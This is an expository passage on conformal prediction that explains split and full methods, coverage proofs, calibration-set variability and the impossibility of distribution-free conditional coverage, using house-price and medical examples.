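# Conformal prediction and the limits of distribution-free coverage guarantees

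## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and how does it do so without a model of the data?

Conformal prediction turns the output of a predictive model into a set of possible answers. The user picks an error rate in advance, say 10%, and the set then contains the true answer with a probability of at least 90%. This holds for any model, from a straight line through a few dozen points to a large neural network, even if its predictions are poor. The user also doesn't have to assume that the data follow a particular distribution. The method requires one condition, which is roughly that the past cases and the new case were equally likely to appear in any order.

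In *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002), Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues used the Boston Housing data, which give the values of 506 houses, from $5,000 to $50,000, and 13 attributes of each. They fitted a regression model to 382 of the houses. Such a model predicts a single price for a new house, say $22,000, and a buyer cannot tell from that number whether to expect an error of $500 or $15,000. So they measured the model's errors on another 99 houses and used the sizes of those errors to put an interval around each prediction for the remaining 25. They repeated this with 100 different splits of the data. With one version of the model and a target of 90% coverage, the median interval was $9,600 wide. An interval of that width around the $22,000 prediction would run from about $17,200 to $26,800.

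That range is a prediction set, the set of answers a conformal method returns for a new case. It is usually an interval for numerical outcomes and a list of labels for a classifier. Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. The user chooses the error rate, called the miscoverage level and written α, so the target coverage is 1 − α. The 99 houses form the calibration set, which consists of cases with known answers that are kept out of training and used only to set the width of the interval. The size of a miss is one example of a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits a case according to the model.

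Other methods for putting an interval around a prediction require stronger assumptions. Bayesian methods need a full probability model. As Papadopoulos and colleagues point out, this means knowing the mechanism behind the data in every detail, which people rarely do. Classical nonparametric statistics needs weaker assumptions, for instance that the outcome varies smoothly with the inputs, but its guarantees often hold only as the sample size goes to infinity. Conformal prediction is distribution-free, meaning its coverage guarantee holds for every probability distribution the data might come from, and it holds at any sample size.

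### Exchangeability

The only condition on the data is exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool, such as a random sample of houses from a city register.

The property also holds in some cases outside those two situations. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example with two yes-or-no outcomes. The pairs (no, no) and (yes, yes) each have probability 1/8, and (no, yes) and (yes, no) each have probability 3/8. The outcomes depend on each other, since a yes makes a no more likely, but the pair is exchangeable because swapping the outcomes leaves the probabilities the same.

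Exchangeability fails when the order of the data carries information. If prices rise over the years and all the calibration houses sold a decade before the new one, the new house can be recognised as the latest sale, and the guarantee no longer holds.

For prediction, the important consequence of exchangeability concerns ranks. If n + 1 exchangeable numbers are all different, the last one is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so each rank has probability 1/(n + 1). This is true whether the numbers are close together or spread over several orders of magnitude, because ranks depend only on order. Conformal prediction needs no model of the data because it uses only ranks.

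### Origins

Vladimir Vovk, one of the method's inventors, was a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) trace the method's main ideas to Kolmogorov's work on random sequences. One of those ideas, a measure of how atypical an element of a sequence is, led to the nonconformity score. In a long row of zeros with a single 1, for example, a very short computer program can pick out the 1, but a program that picks out a particular 0 has to specify its position. Statisticians had also long studied "tolerance regions", which rest on similar mathematics, but had not applied them to the high-dimensional problems of machine learning.

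Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) took the first step in *Learning by Transduction*, a 1998 conference paper whose online copy dates from 2013. They set out to tell handwritten 2s from handwritten 7s with a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a small share of the data points, called support vectors. For each new digit, the procedure fits the machine twice, once with the digit labelled as a 2 and once with it labelled as a 7, and checks each time whether the digit is a support vector. By symmetry, every point has the same chance of being one. Suppose that under the label 7 only 5% of points are support vectors, and the new digit is among them. Then either the digit is not a 7, or an event with a probability of 5% has happened. Gammerman and colleagues compared the risk that the prediction "2" is wrong to the chance that a £1 ticket in a fair lottery wins £20.

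The first results were mixed. After training on 800 digits, the new procedure made five errors on 100 test digits and left one undecided, while an ordinary support vector machine made one error. Gammerman and colleagues concluded that picking the label with the highest confidence is a different task from picking the label most likely to be right. They therefore proposed keeping the ordinary machine's prediction and using the symmetry argument only to attach a confidence value to it. Conformal prediction still divides the work this way. Their method did not yet produce prediction sets, only one label and one confidence value. A year later, *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1999) presented another version, which also reported "credibility", an indicator of how reliable the data behind a prediction are.

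These early procedures had to redo all their computations for every new case. Papadopoulos and colleagues removed the need for this in 2002 by splitting the data, and their version is now the most common. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he, Vovk and Gammerman were writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, the 2005 book that set out the theory. Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues then popularized the method among American statisticians. In *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, Tibshirani (2022) puts the number of machine learning papers on it since 2020 in the thousands.

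### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Split conformal prediction needs cases with known answers, a way to train a model, and a value of α. It runs as follows.

1. Divide the cases at random into a training set and a calibration set. Call the number of calibration cases n.
2. Train the model on the training set alone.
3. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), where x stands for the known facts about a case and y for a candidate answer. A large score means a bad fit. For house prices the simplest choice is the absolute residual, s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|, the distance between a candidate price y and the model's prediction f(x).
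4. Compute the score of every calibration case, using its true answer. This gives n numbers, S₁ to Sₙ.
5. Sort these numbers and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
6. For a new case x, return every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

For most scores, the last step can be done with a formula instead of a search through all possible answers. When the score is the absolute residual, the prediction set is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

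The data are split so that the residuals come from cases the model was not trained on. Tibshirani explains that residuals from the training cases would not work because the model has adapted to those cases, so its residuals there tend to be smaller than its residual on a new case, which breaks the symmetry between old and new. In the extreme, a model that memorises its training data has a residual of zero on every training case, so the interval shrinks to a single point and will almost never contain the price of a new house. Calibration cases are as new to the model as the case it has to predict, so their residuals make a fair comparison.

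Step 5 uses n + 1 because the new case is also part of the ranking. With 20 calibration cases and a 90% target, the conformal rule computes 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, rounds up, and takes the 19th smallest score. A new score falls at or below it with a probability of 19/21, or just over 90%. A more obvious rule would take the value that 90% of the calibration scores do not exceed, which is the 18th smallest score, but the probability would then be only 18/21, or about 86%. The correction matters less as n grows.

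### The theorem and its proof

Write C(X) for the prediction set of a new case with inputs X and true answer Y. Suppose that, given the training set, the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

If, in addition, no two scores are ever equal, then also

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

When people speak of conformal prediction's guarantee, they usually mean the lower bound, which Papadopoulos and colleagues proved for the split method in their 2002 paper. Lei, G'Sell, Rinaldo, Tibshirani and Wasserman added the upper bound in 2018. The upper bound matters because a method could satisfy the lower bound by returning every possible answer every time. With 500 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the two bounds put coverage between 90% and 90.2%.

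In the proof, the same score function s applies to all n + 1 cases because training fixes the model and s before the calibration cases are used. If the cases are exchangeable, their scores are therefore exchangeable too. Assuming for now that there are no ties, the score S of the new case with its true answer is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks among all the scores.

By step 6, the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when S ≤ q, and q is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. If S lies below q, then at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below S, and the rank of S is at most k. If S lies above q, then at least k calibration scores lie below S, and its rank is at least k + 1. So the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when S has one of the ranks 1 to k. There are k such ranks, each with probability 1/(n + 1), and therefore

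P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1).

Since k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, it is at least (1 − α)(n + 1) and less than (1 − α)(n + 1) + 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives both bounds. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite, so the set contains every possible answer and coverage is 100%, which satisfies both bounds.

Ties between scores do not weaken the lower bound. If we break every tie at random, the rank of S is again uniform, and whenever that rank is k or lower, S is still no larger than q. Coverage is therefore at least k/(n + 1). Ties can only raise it, sometimes by a lot. For example, if a score gives every answer the same value, the set contains all answers and coverage is 100% whatever the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore add a term to the upper bound, the probability that the new score equals one of the others. In practice, a user can avoid ties by adding a tiny amount of random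 noise to the scores.

The probability in the theorem is taken over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. This is called marginal coverage. Because it is an average, a particular calibration set may give somewhat more or less than 90% coverage, and coverage may be higher for some kinds of cases than for others.

### An example with 19 houses

Suppose a calibration set has 19 houses, and the sorted absolute residuals, in thousands of dollars, are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.5, 2.9, 3.1, 3.4, 3.8, 4.2, 4.7, 5.6 and 11.3. For 90% coverage, α = 0.1. Then (1 − α)(n + 1) = 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest residual, 5.6. For a house with a predicted value of $22,000, the prediction set runs from $16,400 to $27,600.

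The new house brings the total to 20, and its residual is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. The interval contains the true price if the rank is 18 or lower, so coverage is 18/20, the 90% the user asked for.

When the calibration set is small, the available coverage levels are far apart. With 19 houses they are multiples of 1/20, so a user who asks for 92% coverage gets the 19th smallest residual and 95% coverage. The interval then widens from 5.6 to 11.3 on either side, because the 19th residual happens to be large. For 96% coverage, the user would need the 20th smallest of 19 residuals, which does not exist, so the interval becomes infinite.

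With 8 houses this already happens at 90%. The rule gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, and there is no ninth residual. A footnote in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the convention that the k-th smallest value of a list with fewer than k entries is plus infinity, so the prediction set for every house is the entire number line. Even the largest of the 8 residuals would give a coverage of only 8/9, or 88.9%, and without further assumptions nothing in the data limits how far beyond it the next residual might fall. A ninth house is enough to make the interval finite. In general the threshold is finite only if α is at least 1/(n + 1), which requires at least 99 calibration cases for a miscoverage level of 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

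The same arithmetic makes the published Boston results look a little odd. With 99 calibration houses and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest residual, and coverage should average 90/100 over random splits. Papadopoulos and colleagues report 93.6%, 97.5% and 97.7% for three versions of their model, and they take these figures as confirmation that the method is valid. The figures do satisfy the lower bound, but the upper bound, which would have shown that they were too high, came 16 years later. By Angelopoulos and Bates's formula, an average over 100 random splits with 25 test houses each should typically differ from 90% by only about 0.7 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the excess. For one model, coverage even drops from 97.7% to 97.2% as the target rises from 90% to 95%, which cannot happen on the same splits because the intervals only get wider. Perhaps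 the splits were not fully random, or the tables contain errors.

### Full conformal prediction

The drawback of splitting is that the calibration cases don't help improve the model. Full conformal prediction, the older form of the method, uses every case for both training and calibration. It instead restores the symmetry between old and new cases by adding the new case to the training data.

Because the new case's answer is unknown, the procedure tries every possible answer. For each candidate y, it treats y as the true answer, adds (x, y) to the n known cases, and retrains the model on all n + 1. It then computes the nonconformity scores of all n + 1 cases under that model. It includes y in the prediction set if the new case's score is no larger than the k-th smallest of the other n scores, with k as before.

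The guarantee and the argument are the same as for the split method, except that the argument relies on the one pass through the loop that uses the true answer. In that pass, all n + 1 cases are genuine and training treats them all alike, so their scores are exchangeable and the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank. The true answer therefore passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. The other passes train on false answers, and their results affect only the size of the set. The argument requires a training procedure that ignores the order of the cases, so it would fail for one that gave more weight to later cases.

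Conformal prediction can be seen as a series of significance tests, one for each candidate answer y. Each test counts the cases whose score is at least as large as the new case's, including the new case itself, and divides by n + 1. The result is a p-value for the hypothesis that the new case with answer y belongs with the others, and the prediction set contains every y whose p-value is above α. Papadopoulos and colleagues also presented the split method in this form. In the example with 19 houses, two calibration residuals are larger than 5.0, so a price 5.0 away from the prediction has a p-value of 3/20 = 0.15 and stays in the set. Only one is larger than 6.0, so a price 6.0 away has a p-value of 2/20 = 0.10, which is not above α, and is left out.

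Split conformal prediction trains only one model, whereas full conformal prediction trains a model for every candidate answer in every new case. Computing intervals for the 25 Boston test houses by trying all prices from $5,000 to $50,000 in steps of $100 would require 451 training runs per house, or 11,275 in total. This is manageable for a small linear model but infeasible for a large neural network. Linear regression and a few related methods have shortcuts that avoid most of the work.

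The split version can give up accuracy in return for less computation, but the loss on the Boston data was limited. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared their method with two earlier procedures that recompute everything for each new case. The split intervals were narrower than those of the first procedure at every level, with a mean width of $10,800 against $12,400 at 90%. Compared with the second, they were wider at 90%, with a median of $9,500 against $7,500, but narrower at 99%, with a median of $15,600 against $18,800. This is one small data set, and the earlier procedures were not the best possible ones. Full conformal prediction can still be worth the extra computation when there are few cases and the model is quick to fit.

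One of the methods in between is the jackknife+, which trains n models, each with a different case left out, so every case can be used for calibration with a model that did not train on it. But its proven guarantee is weaker, with coverage of at least 1 − 2α, or 80% when the user asks for 90%.

### The choice of score

The proof works for any score function s, good or bad, that treats the calibration cases and the new case alike. The score determines the size and shape of the prediction sets, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call choosing it the single most important decision in applying the method.

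The absolute residual gives every case an interval of the same width, which is reasonable if the model is about equally accurate everywhere. If the model is accurate for cheap houses and erratic for expensive ones, the intervals will be too wide for the cheap houses and too narrow for the expensive ones, even though coverage is right on average. One remedy, already in the 2002 paper, is to divide the residual by an estimate of the error for that house. The threshold is then a multiple of the expected error, so the interval is wider where the model is expected to be less accurate. For one of the Boston models, this reduced the median width at 99% from $29,400 to $23,500. In a simulation shown by Tibshirani, where the noise varies with the input, the same change cut the average length from 1.247 to 1.105, while coverage stayed at about 90%.

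Conformalized quantile regression goes further and drops the symmetry around a central prediction. Here the underlying model predicts two numbers for each case, a low one that the outcome should fall below 5% of the time and a high one that it should exceed 5% of the time. Taken by themselves these two numbers form a 90% interval, but only if the model is right. The nonconformity score measures how far outside the interval an answer falls:

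s(x, y) = max(low(x) − y, y − high(x)).

The score is positive when the true value falls outside the model's interval and negative when it falls inside. Calibration produces a threshold q as usual, and the prediction set runs from low(x) − q to high(x) + q. Suppose the model gives a house a range of $15,000 to $30,000. If its ranges are too narrow on the calibration set, q might be $1,200, and the range becomes $13,800 to $31,200. If they are too wide, q is negative, and a value of −$800 would narrow the range to between $15,800 and $29,200.

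Classification needs a different score, since there is no distance between labels. Most classifiers output an estimated probability for each class, and Angelopoulos and Bates use 1 minus that probability as the score. Suppose calibration on 500 images gives a threshold of 0.85. The set then includes every class with an estimated probability of at least 0.15. An image with estimates of 0.55 for fox squirrel, 0.25 for marmot and 0.12 for grey fox gets the set {fox squirrel, marmot}. A clearer image, with an estimate of 0.97 for fox squirrel, gets only that label, so the size of the set gives some idea of how difficult the case is. The estimates may be badly off, as those of neural networks often are. If the network is overconfident, the true class will sometimes have a very low estimate, which raises the threshold and lets more classes into the set.

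This score yields the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets use a different score to reduce this imbalance. They rank the classes from most to least likely and score each class by adding its estimated probability to those of all the classes ranked above it. Marmot, in the example, scores 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80. Classes are added to the set in order until their total probability reaches the threshold, so the set is larger when the probability is spread over many classes.

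Since validity does not depend on the score, it does not depend on the model either. If a model values every house at zero, its residuals are the prices. When nine houses in ten cost less than $35,000, the threshold is near $35,000, and every house gets the interval from −$35,000 to $35,000. This interval contains the true price about 90% of the time, but a buyer learns nothing from it about any particular house. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point with scores that are random noise. In a problem with ten classes and α = 0.1, each class would enter the set with a probability of about 90%, and the typical set would hold nine of the ten labels, picked at random.

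Real models fall somewhere between these caricatures and perfection, as Tibshirani illustrates with simulations from Lei and colleagues' 2018 paper. The simulations had 200 cases with 2,000 input variables each, which is a hard setting, and applied conformal prediction to five learning algorithms, including the lasso (a form of linear regression that discards most variables) and random forests. The simulated data included linear and nonlinear relationships, heavy-tailed errors and noise of uneven size. Coverage was close to 90% for every algorithm and nearly every setting of its tuning parameters. Interval length varied widely, rising and falling with the algorithm's error on test data. Tibshirani's explanation is that coverage counts each part of an interval by how often the outcome lands there, whereas length counts every part equally. A poor model's intervals include many values that hardly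 ever occur, which add a lot of length but almost no coverage.

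## Does the guarantee hold for the one calibration set a user has?

The 90% in the coverage theorem is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case, but in practice a user draws the calibration set only once. An estate agent with the 19 houses from the earlier example would compute the $5,600 threshold and use it for every house over the next year. If the model predicted those 19 houses unusually well, the threshold is too low and all the year's intervals are too narrow. This is consistent with the theorem because other agents, with other samples of 19 houses, get thresholds that are too high, and coverage averaged over all the agents is still 90%.

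A user needs to know the calibration-conditional coverage, which is the coverage over new cases for one calibration set. Its average over calibration sets is the marginal coverage in the theorem. Its spread around that average has an exact formula that holds for any model and any error distribution.

### How coverage varies between calibration sets

Suppose the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous, so there are no ties. For each calibration score, let U be the share of the population of scores that lies below it. A randomly drawn score has a 30% chance of being among the lowest 30% of scores, and the same holds for any other percentage, so U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A prediction set contains the true answer when the new score is at most the threshold q, the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. Coverage is therefore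 the share of the population below q. This share is the k-th smallest of the n values of U, which are independent and uniform.

For that number to land at a value t, k − 1 of the others must fall below t and n − k above it. Its density is therefore proportional to t^(k − 1) × (1 − t)^(n − k), which is a Beta distribution:

coverage, given the calibration set, ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

The mean is k/(n + 1), the same value the rank argument gave for marginal coverage. If p is this mean, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/(n + 2)), which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, give this short proof and point out that each deployed predictor's coverage is a single draw from the distribution.

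With 10 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the rule computes 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 and takes the largest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten scores come from the lowest 85% of the population, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. For larger sets, the chance that coverage is below 85% is the binomial probability that at least k of n scores come from the lowest 85%. At a 90% target, the formula gives:

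| Calibration cases | Threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th smallest score | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 19.7% |
| 50 | 46th | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11.2% |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | 181st | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.001% |

The agent with 19 houses has about a 20% chance of coverage below 85%. This is about the same as with 10 houses, because rounding raises the average coverage with 10 to 90.9%. With 19 houses, the chance of coverage below 80% is 8%.

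More calibration data makes shortfalls in coverage smaller but not rarer. The chance that a user's coverage is below the 90% target is 35% with 10 calibration cases, 45% with 100 and 48% with 1,000.

The marginal theorem needs only exchangeability, while this derivation uses independence. Ramos and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Marques that partly removes the need for independence. If the calibration cases and a long run of new cases are exchangeable together, the share of new cases that the sets cover approaches a value with the same Beta distribution. But in a simulated time series with 50 calibration scores, Ramos and colleagues found that the more strongly each score resembled the one before it, the more the coverage of the next case varied.

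### Small calibration sets in medicine and engineering

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on microscope images of stained colon tissue. They trained a model on 10,000 images to assign each image to one of nine tissue types, two of which are associated with colorectal cancer. They divided part of the remaining images into many calibration sets of 10 to 200 images and used the rest to measure the coverage each set produced.

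Average coverage was above 90% at every calibration set size, as the theorem requires. But 19% of the sets with 10 images gave coverage below 85%. Coverage varied less with 50 images, and the shortfall disappeared only at 200. The 19% almost exactly matches the formula's 0.85¹⁰, which doesn't depend on the model or the images.

Kladny and colleagues object to how people use the theorem. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so it would describe a hospital's own results only if the hospital repeatedly collected a fresh set, which the researchers consider infeasible in clinical practice. Yet papers often advertise that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, which sounds promising for hospitals because their labelled data are scarce. A hospital that calibrates once on 10 images and then serves thousands of patients has a one in five chance of missing the true tissue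 type in more than 15% of them.

Engineers have the same problem even when their data sets look large. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) discuss models that replace computationally demanding simulations in aircraft design. An engineer may want a separate error estimate for each region of the aircraft's surface, but the data set often has few points in any one region. They propose replacing the guarantee on average coverage with a guarantee for the single predictor in use, and have released software that builds predictors to meet it.

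With thousands of calibration cases, coverage varies little from one calibration set to another. In *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, Colombo (2026) calibrated on an eighth of each of several data sets, with a target coverage of 95%. Over ten random splits, the standard method's coverage had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images, and 1.2 points on a much smaller set of crime statistics. Part of this variation comes from the limited size of the test sets.

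### A guarantee for a single calibration set

A user can't know whether a particular calibration set is a lucky one, but can limit the probability of an unlucky one. Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, a revised version of a 2012 conference paper, proved a guarantee with two parameters. The user chooses a small probability δ of drawing a bad calibration set. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

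coverage ≥ 1 − α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

*A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives an elementary proof. Suppose the target is 90% but coverage is below 85%. Then the threshold lies below the level that cuts off the lowest 85% of the population of scores. By construction, at least 90% of the calibration scores are at or below the threshold, so they are also below that level. The calibration set is then like an opinion poll that found at least 90% support for something that at most 85% of the population supports. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of such polls, limits the probability of an error of γ or more to e^(−2nγ²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for γ gives Vovk's formula.

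The formula is simple but understates the coverage that can be guaranteed. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it guarantees coverage of 77.8% with 100 calibration cases and 86.1% with 1,000. Vovk also gives a version that uses the binomial distribution directly, which raises these figures to 84.8% and 88.4%. For continuous scores this version is exact, so no better guarantee is possible for the same threshold.

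Kladny and colleagues describe guarantees of this kind as informative only for very large calibration sets. With 10 cases, the exact version guarantees only 74% coverage, because coverage varies that much from one calibration set to another. With 200 cases, it already guarantees about 86%. Whether a few hundred labelled cases count as a large set depends on the disease.

A user can get a stronger guarantee by collecting more calibration data. With the standard threshold for a 90% target, a user needs about 650 cases by the exact calculation, or about 3,700 by the simple formula, to have a 95% probability of at least 88% coverage. Raising the floor to 89% halves the allowed shortfall but takes about 2,500 cases by the exact calculation, roughly four times as many. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the inverse of the Beta distribution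 in this way to set the size of the calibration set. When the total amount of data is fixed, the extra cases must come from the training set. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes this trade-off, in which more training data make the model more accurate and more calibration data bring coverage closer to its target.

The alternative is to keep n and raise the threshold. Suppose a user with 1,000 calibration cases wants to be 95% sure that coverage is at least 90%. The binomial calculation sets the threshold at the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st, which raises average coverage to 91.5%. With 100 cases, the threshold is the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, and average coverage rises to 95%. With fewer than 29 cases, even using the largest score can't give 95% confidence. With 28 cases, for example, the chance that all the scores come from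 the lowest 90% of the population is 5.2%, which is above the 5% the user allows.

Vovk's paper also uses the simple formula to adjust the ordinary method, subtracting √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from α before running it. For 1,000 cases, this lowers α from 10% to 6.1% and selects the 940th score, so the intervals are wider than necessary.

Duchi also proves a bound that takes account of α. With high probability, coverage is within a constant multiple of √(α(1 − α)/n) of the target. Taking account of α makes the most difference when α is small. With α = 1%, δ = 5% and 1,000 cases, Vovk's simple formula guarantees only 95.1% coverage, allowing almost five times the error rate the user asked for. Duchi's bound guarantees 97.7%, and the exact calculation about 98.4%. Duchi notes that no method could do much better, because n labelled cases are not enough to estimate a fixed predictor's coverage any more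 precisely.

### Recht's objection and Cherian's reply

In early 2024 the computer scientist Ben Recht criticised conformal prediction in a series of blog posts. Hullman (2024) summarises the posts in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* and, in a comment, quotes his charge that the guarantees confuse the probability that the algorithm is correct with the probability that the prediction is correct. In the housing example, 90% is the success rate of the whole procedure of drawing 19 houses, computing a threshold, and predicting the price of one more house. The interval from $16,400 to $27,600 for one specific house is a single output of this procedure, and the theorem does not give the probability that it contains that house's price.

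Recht also remarked that the method can guarantee 95% coverage from two data points. That is true, but with two calibration cases the split method gives an infinite interval. Hullman accepted the limitations Recht listed and added that ordinary confidence intervals have drawn similar complaints, since their guarantees also apply to the method rather than to the particular interval a user has.

*On conformal prediction*, Cherian's reply to Recht, uses the example of a university admissions officer who wants a range for an applicant's final grade average. The officer might worry about coverage for this particular applicant, or about coverage with the particular set of past students used for calibration. The post addresses the second worry. It compares the conformal threshold with one that lacks the n + 1 correction, which an analyst who had never heard of the method would probably choose.

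When αn is a whole number, as with α = 0.1 and n = 100, the two thresholds are neighbouring scores. The analyst's threshold is the 90th smallest score, with an average coverage of 90/101 = 89.1%, and the conformal threshold is the 91st, with 91/101 = 90.1%. The conformal correction removes a bias of about one percentage point, but the coverage of either threshold has a standard deviation of about three points across calibration sets. Cherian simulated 10,000 calibration sets of 100 scores and also found a spread much wider than the bias. The correction is of order 1/n and the sampling error is of order 1/√n, so the sampling error shrinks more slowly as n grows.

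Cherian thinks most of conformal prediction's benefit comes from the score and from splitting the data. If the analyst used errors on the training cases instead of held-out ones, the bias would be of order p/n, where p is the number of parameters in the model. For a large model, this bias can far exceed the sampling error. Duchi's results support Cherian's view because he proves them for the analyst's uncorrected threshold. Duchi also points out that full conformal prediction, which does not split the data, cannot offer a comparable high-probability guarantee for the data set a user has.

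In replying to Recht, Cherian concedes a good deal. The reply treats the exact finite-sample guarantee, the property conformal prediction is best known for, as a small adjustment to an ordinary estimate from held-out data. It also shows that the uncertainty from the calibration set is about the same in kind and size as the uncertainty in a model's error rate measured on n test cases.

The correction is still worth making when α is small and calibration data are few. With α = 1% and 100 cases, the uncorrected threshold is the 99th smallest score. Its average coverage is 99/101, or 98.0%, so the error rate is about twice what the user asked for. The conformal rule uses the largest score, which raises average coverage to 99.0%.

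## Can coverage be guaranteed for each individual case?

Cherian's admissions officer also worries about coverage for the particular applicant. More calibration data or a higher threshold does not settle this worry, because the 90% is an average over new cases too.

Average coverage can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, with prediction sets that target 90% coverage. If the sets contain the true outcome only half the time for 20% of the patients and always for the other 80%, overall coverage is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 100% = 90%, exactly on target. Barber and colleagues point out that with a 95% target, coverage could even be zero for everyone under 25. This is possible whenever patients under 25 make up at most 5% of the total.

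These patients would want a guarantee on conditional coverage, which is the coverage for new cases with one particular input x. The requirement is

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for almost every x, meaning that any exceptions have a total probability of zero. The probability still averages over calibration sets, but no longer over patients. A method that meets this requirement also has marginal coverage, since an average of numbers that are all at least 90% is at least 90%. The converse fails, as in the clinic.

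Vovk found uneven coverage in a spam filter. He set the miscoverage level at 5% and averaged the results over eight random splits of 4,601 messages. The prediction sets missed the true label for 6.7% of messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% of those with many.

A poor choice of score can make coverage vary from case to case even where the data give no reason for it. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which x and y are independent standard normal variables. Since x is useless for predicting y, the best 90% interval runs from −1.64 to 1.64 whatever x is. Suppose the score measures how rare the pair (x, y) is. The prediction set for x is then the vertical slice at x through the smallest region that holds 90% of the pairs, which is a disc with a radius of 2.15. At x = 0 the slice runs from −2.15 to 2.15 and covers 97% of outcomes. At x = 2 it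 runs from −0.78 to 0.78 and covers 56%, and when x is above 2.15 or below −2.15 it is empty.

### The impossibility theorem

A better score would fix that example, but no score or method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution and still be useful. Vovk proved this in 2012, as did Lei and Wasserman. Their results concern inputs for which any exact value has probability zero, such as a patient's weight or any list of measurements that includes it. Blood group is different because many patients share the same one, so a given group has positive probability.

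Suppose a method has distribution-free conditional coverage. For numerical outcomes, Vovk shows that at almost every input whose individual probability is zero, the prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α, so its expected length is infinite. For classification, the set at such an input includes each label, however implausible, with probability at least 1 − α. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the set therefore contains at least 900 labels on average.

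Under the theorem, the sets are this large even if the outcomes lie almost exactly on a straight line, because the method has to be valid for every distribution and cannot determine whether the one at hand is easy.

A method can guarantee coverage for each individual case by ignoring the data and returning every possible answer with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. Its conditional coverage is exactly 1 − α at every x. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) shows that when the outcomes lie in a limited range, no method with this guarantee has a smaller expected prediction set size at any input whose probability is zero.

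Their proof can be illustrated with house prices between $5,000 and $50,000. Suppose a method has distribution-free conditional coverage at every x. Let P be the true distribution and x₀ an input that has probability zero under P. A second distribution, P′, is identical to P except at x₀, where every price in the range is equally likely. Because x₀ has probability zero, a sample from P′ has the same distribution as a sample from P. The method therefore returns the same sets at x₀, with the same probabilities, under P and P′.

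But the guarantee also applies to P′. Under P′ the price at x₀ is uniform, so a set's chance of containing it equals the share of the price range the set covers. This share must average at least 1 − α under P′, and therefore under P. At a 90% target, the expected length is at least 90% of the $45,000 range, or $40,500, whereas one version of the ordinary conformal intervals for Boston had a mean width of $10,800. If outcomes are unbounded, the same argument applies to ever wider ranges, so the expected length is infinite.

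Viewed as a significance test, such a method rejects a price picked at random from the whole range at most 10% of the time. It may also reject the true price up to 10% of the time, so the test has no power to distinguish the true price from a random one.

Changing the distribution at a single point works only if the guarantee has to hold at every x. Vovk, like Lei and Wasserman, allows exceptions with a total probability of zero, and so changes the distribution in a tiny region instead. If that region has probability one in a million, a sample of 1,000 cases has only a 0.1% chance of including anything from it. One can therefore almost never tell from the sample whether outcomes in the region are tightly clustered or widely scattered, and a method that has to be valid either way must allow for widely scattered ones.

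### Coverage for every large subgroup

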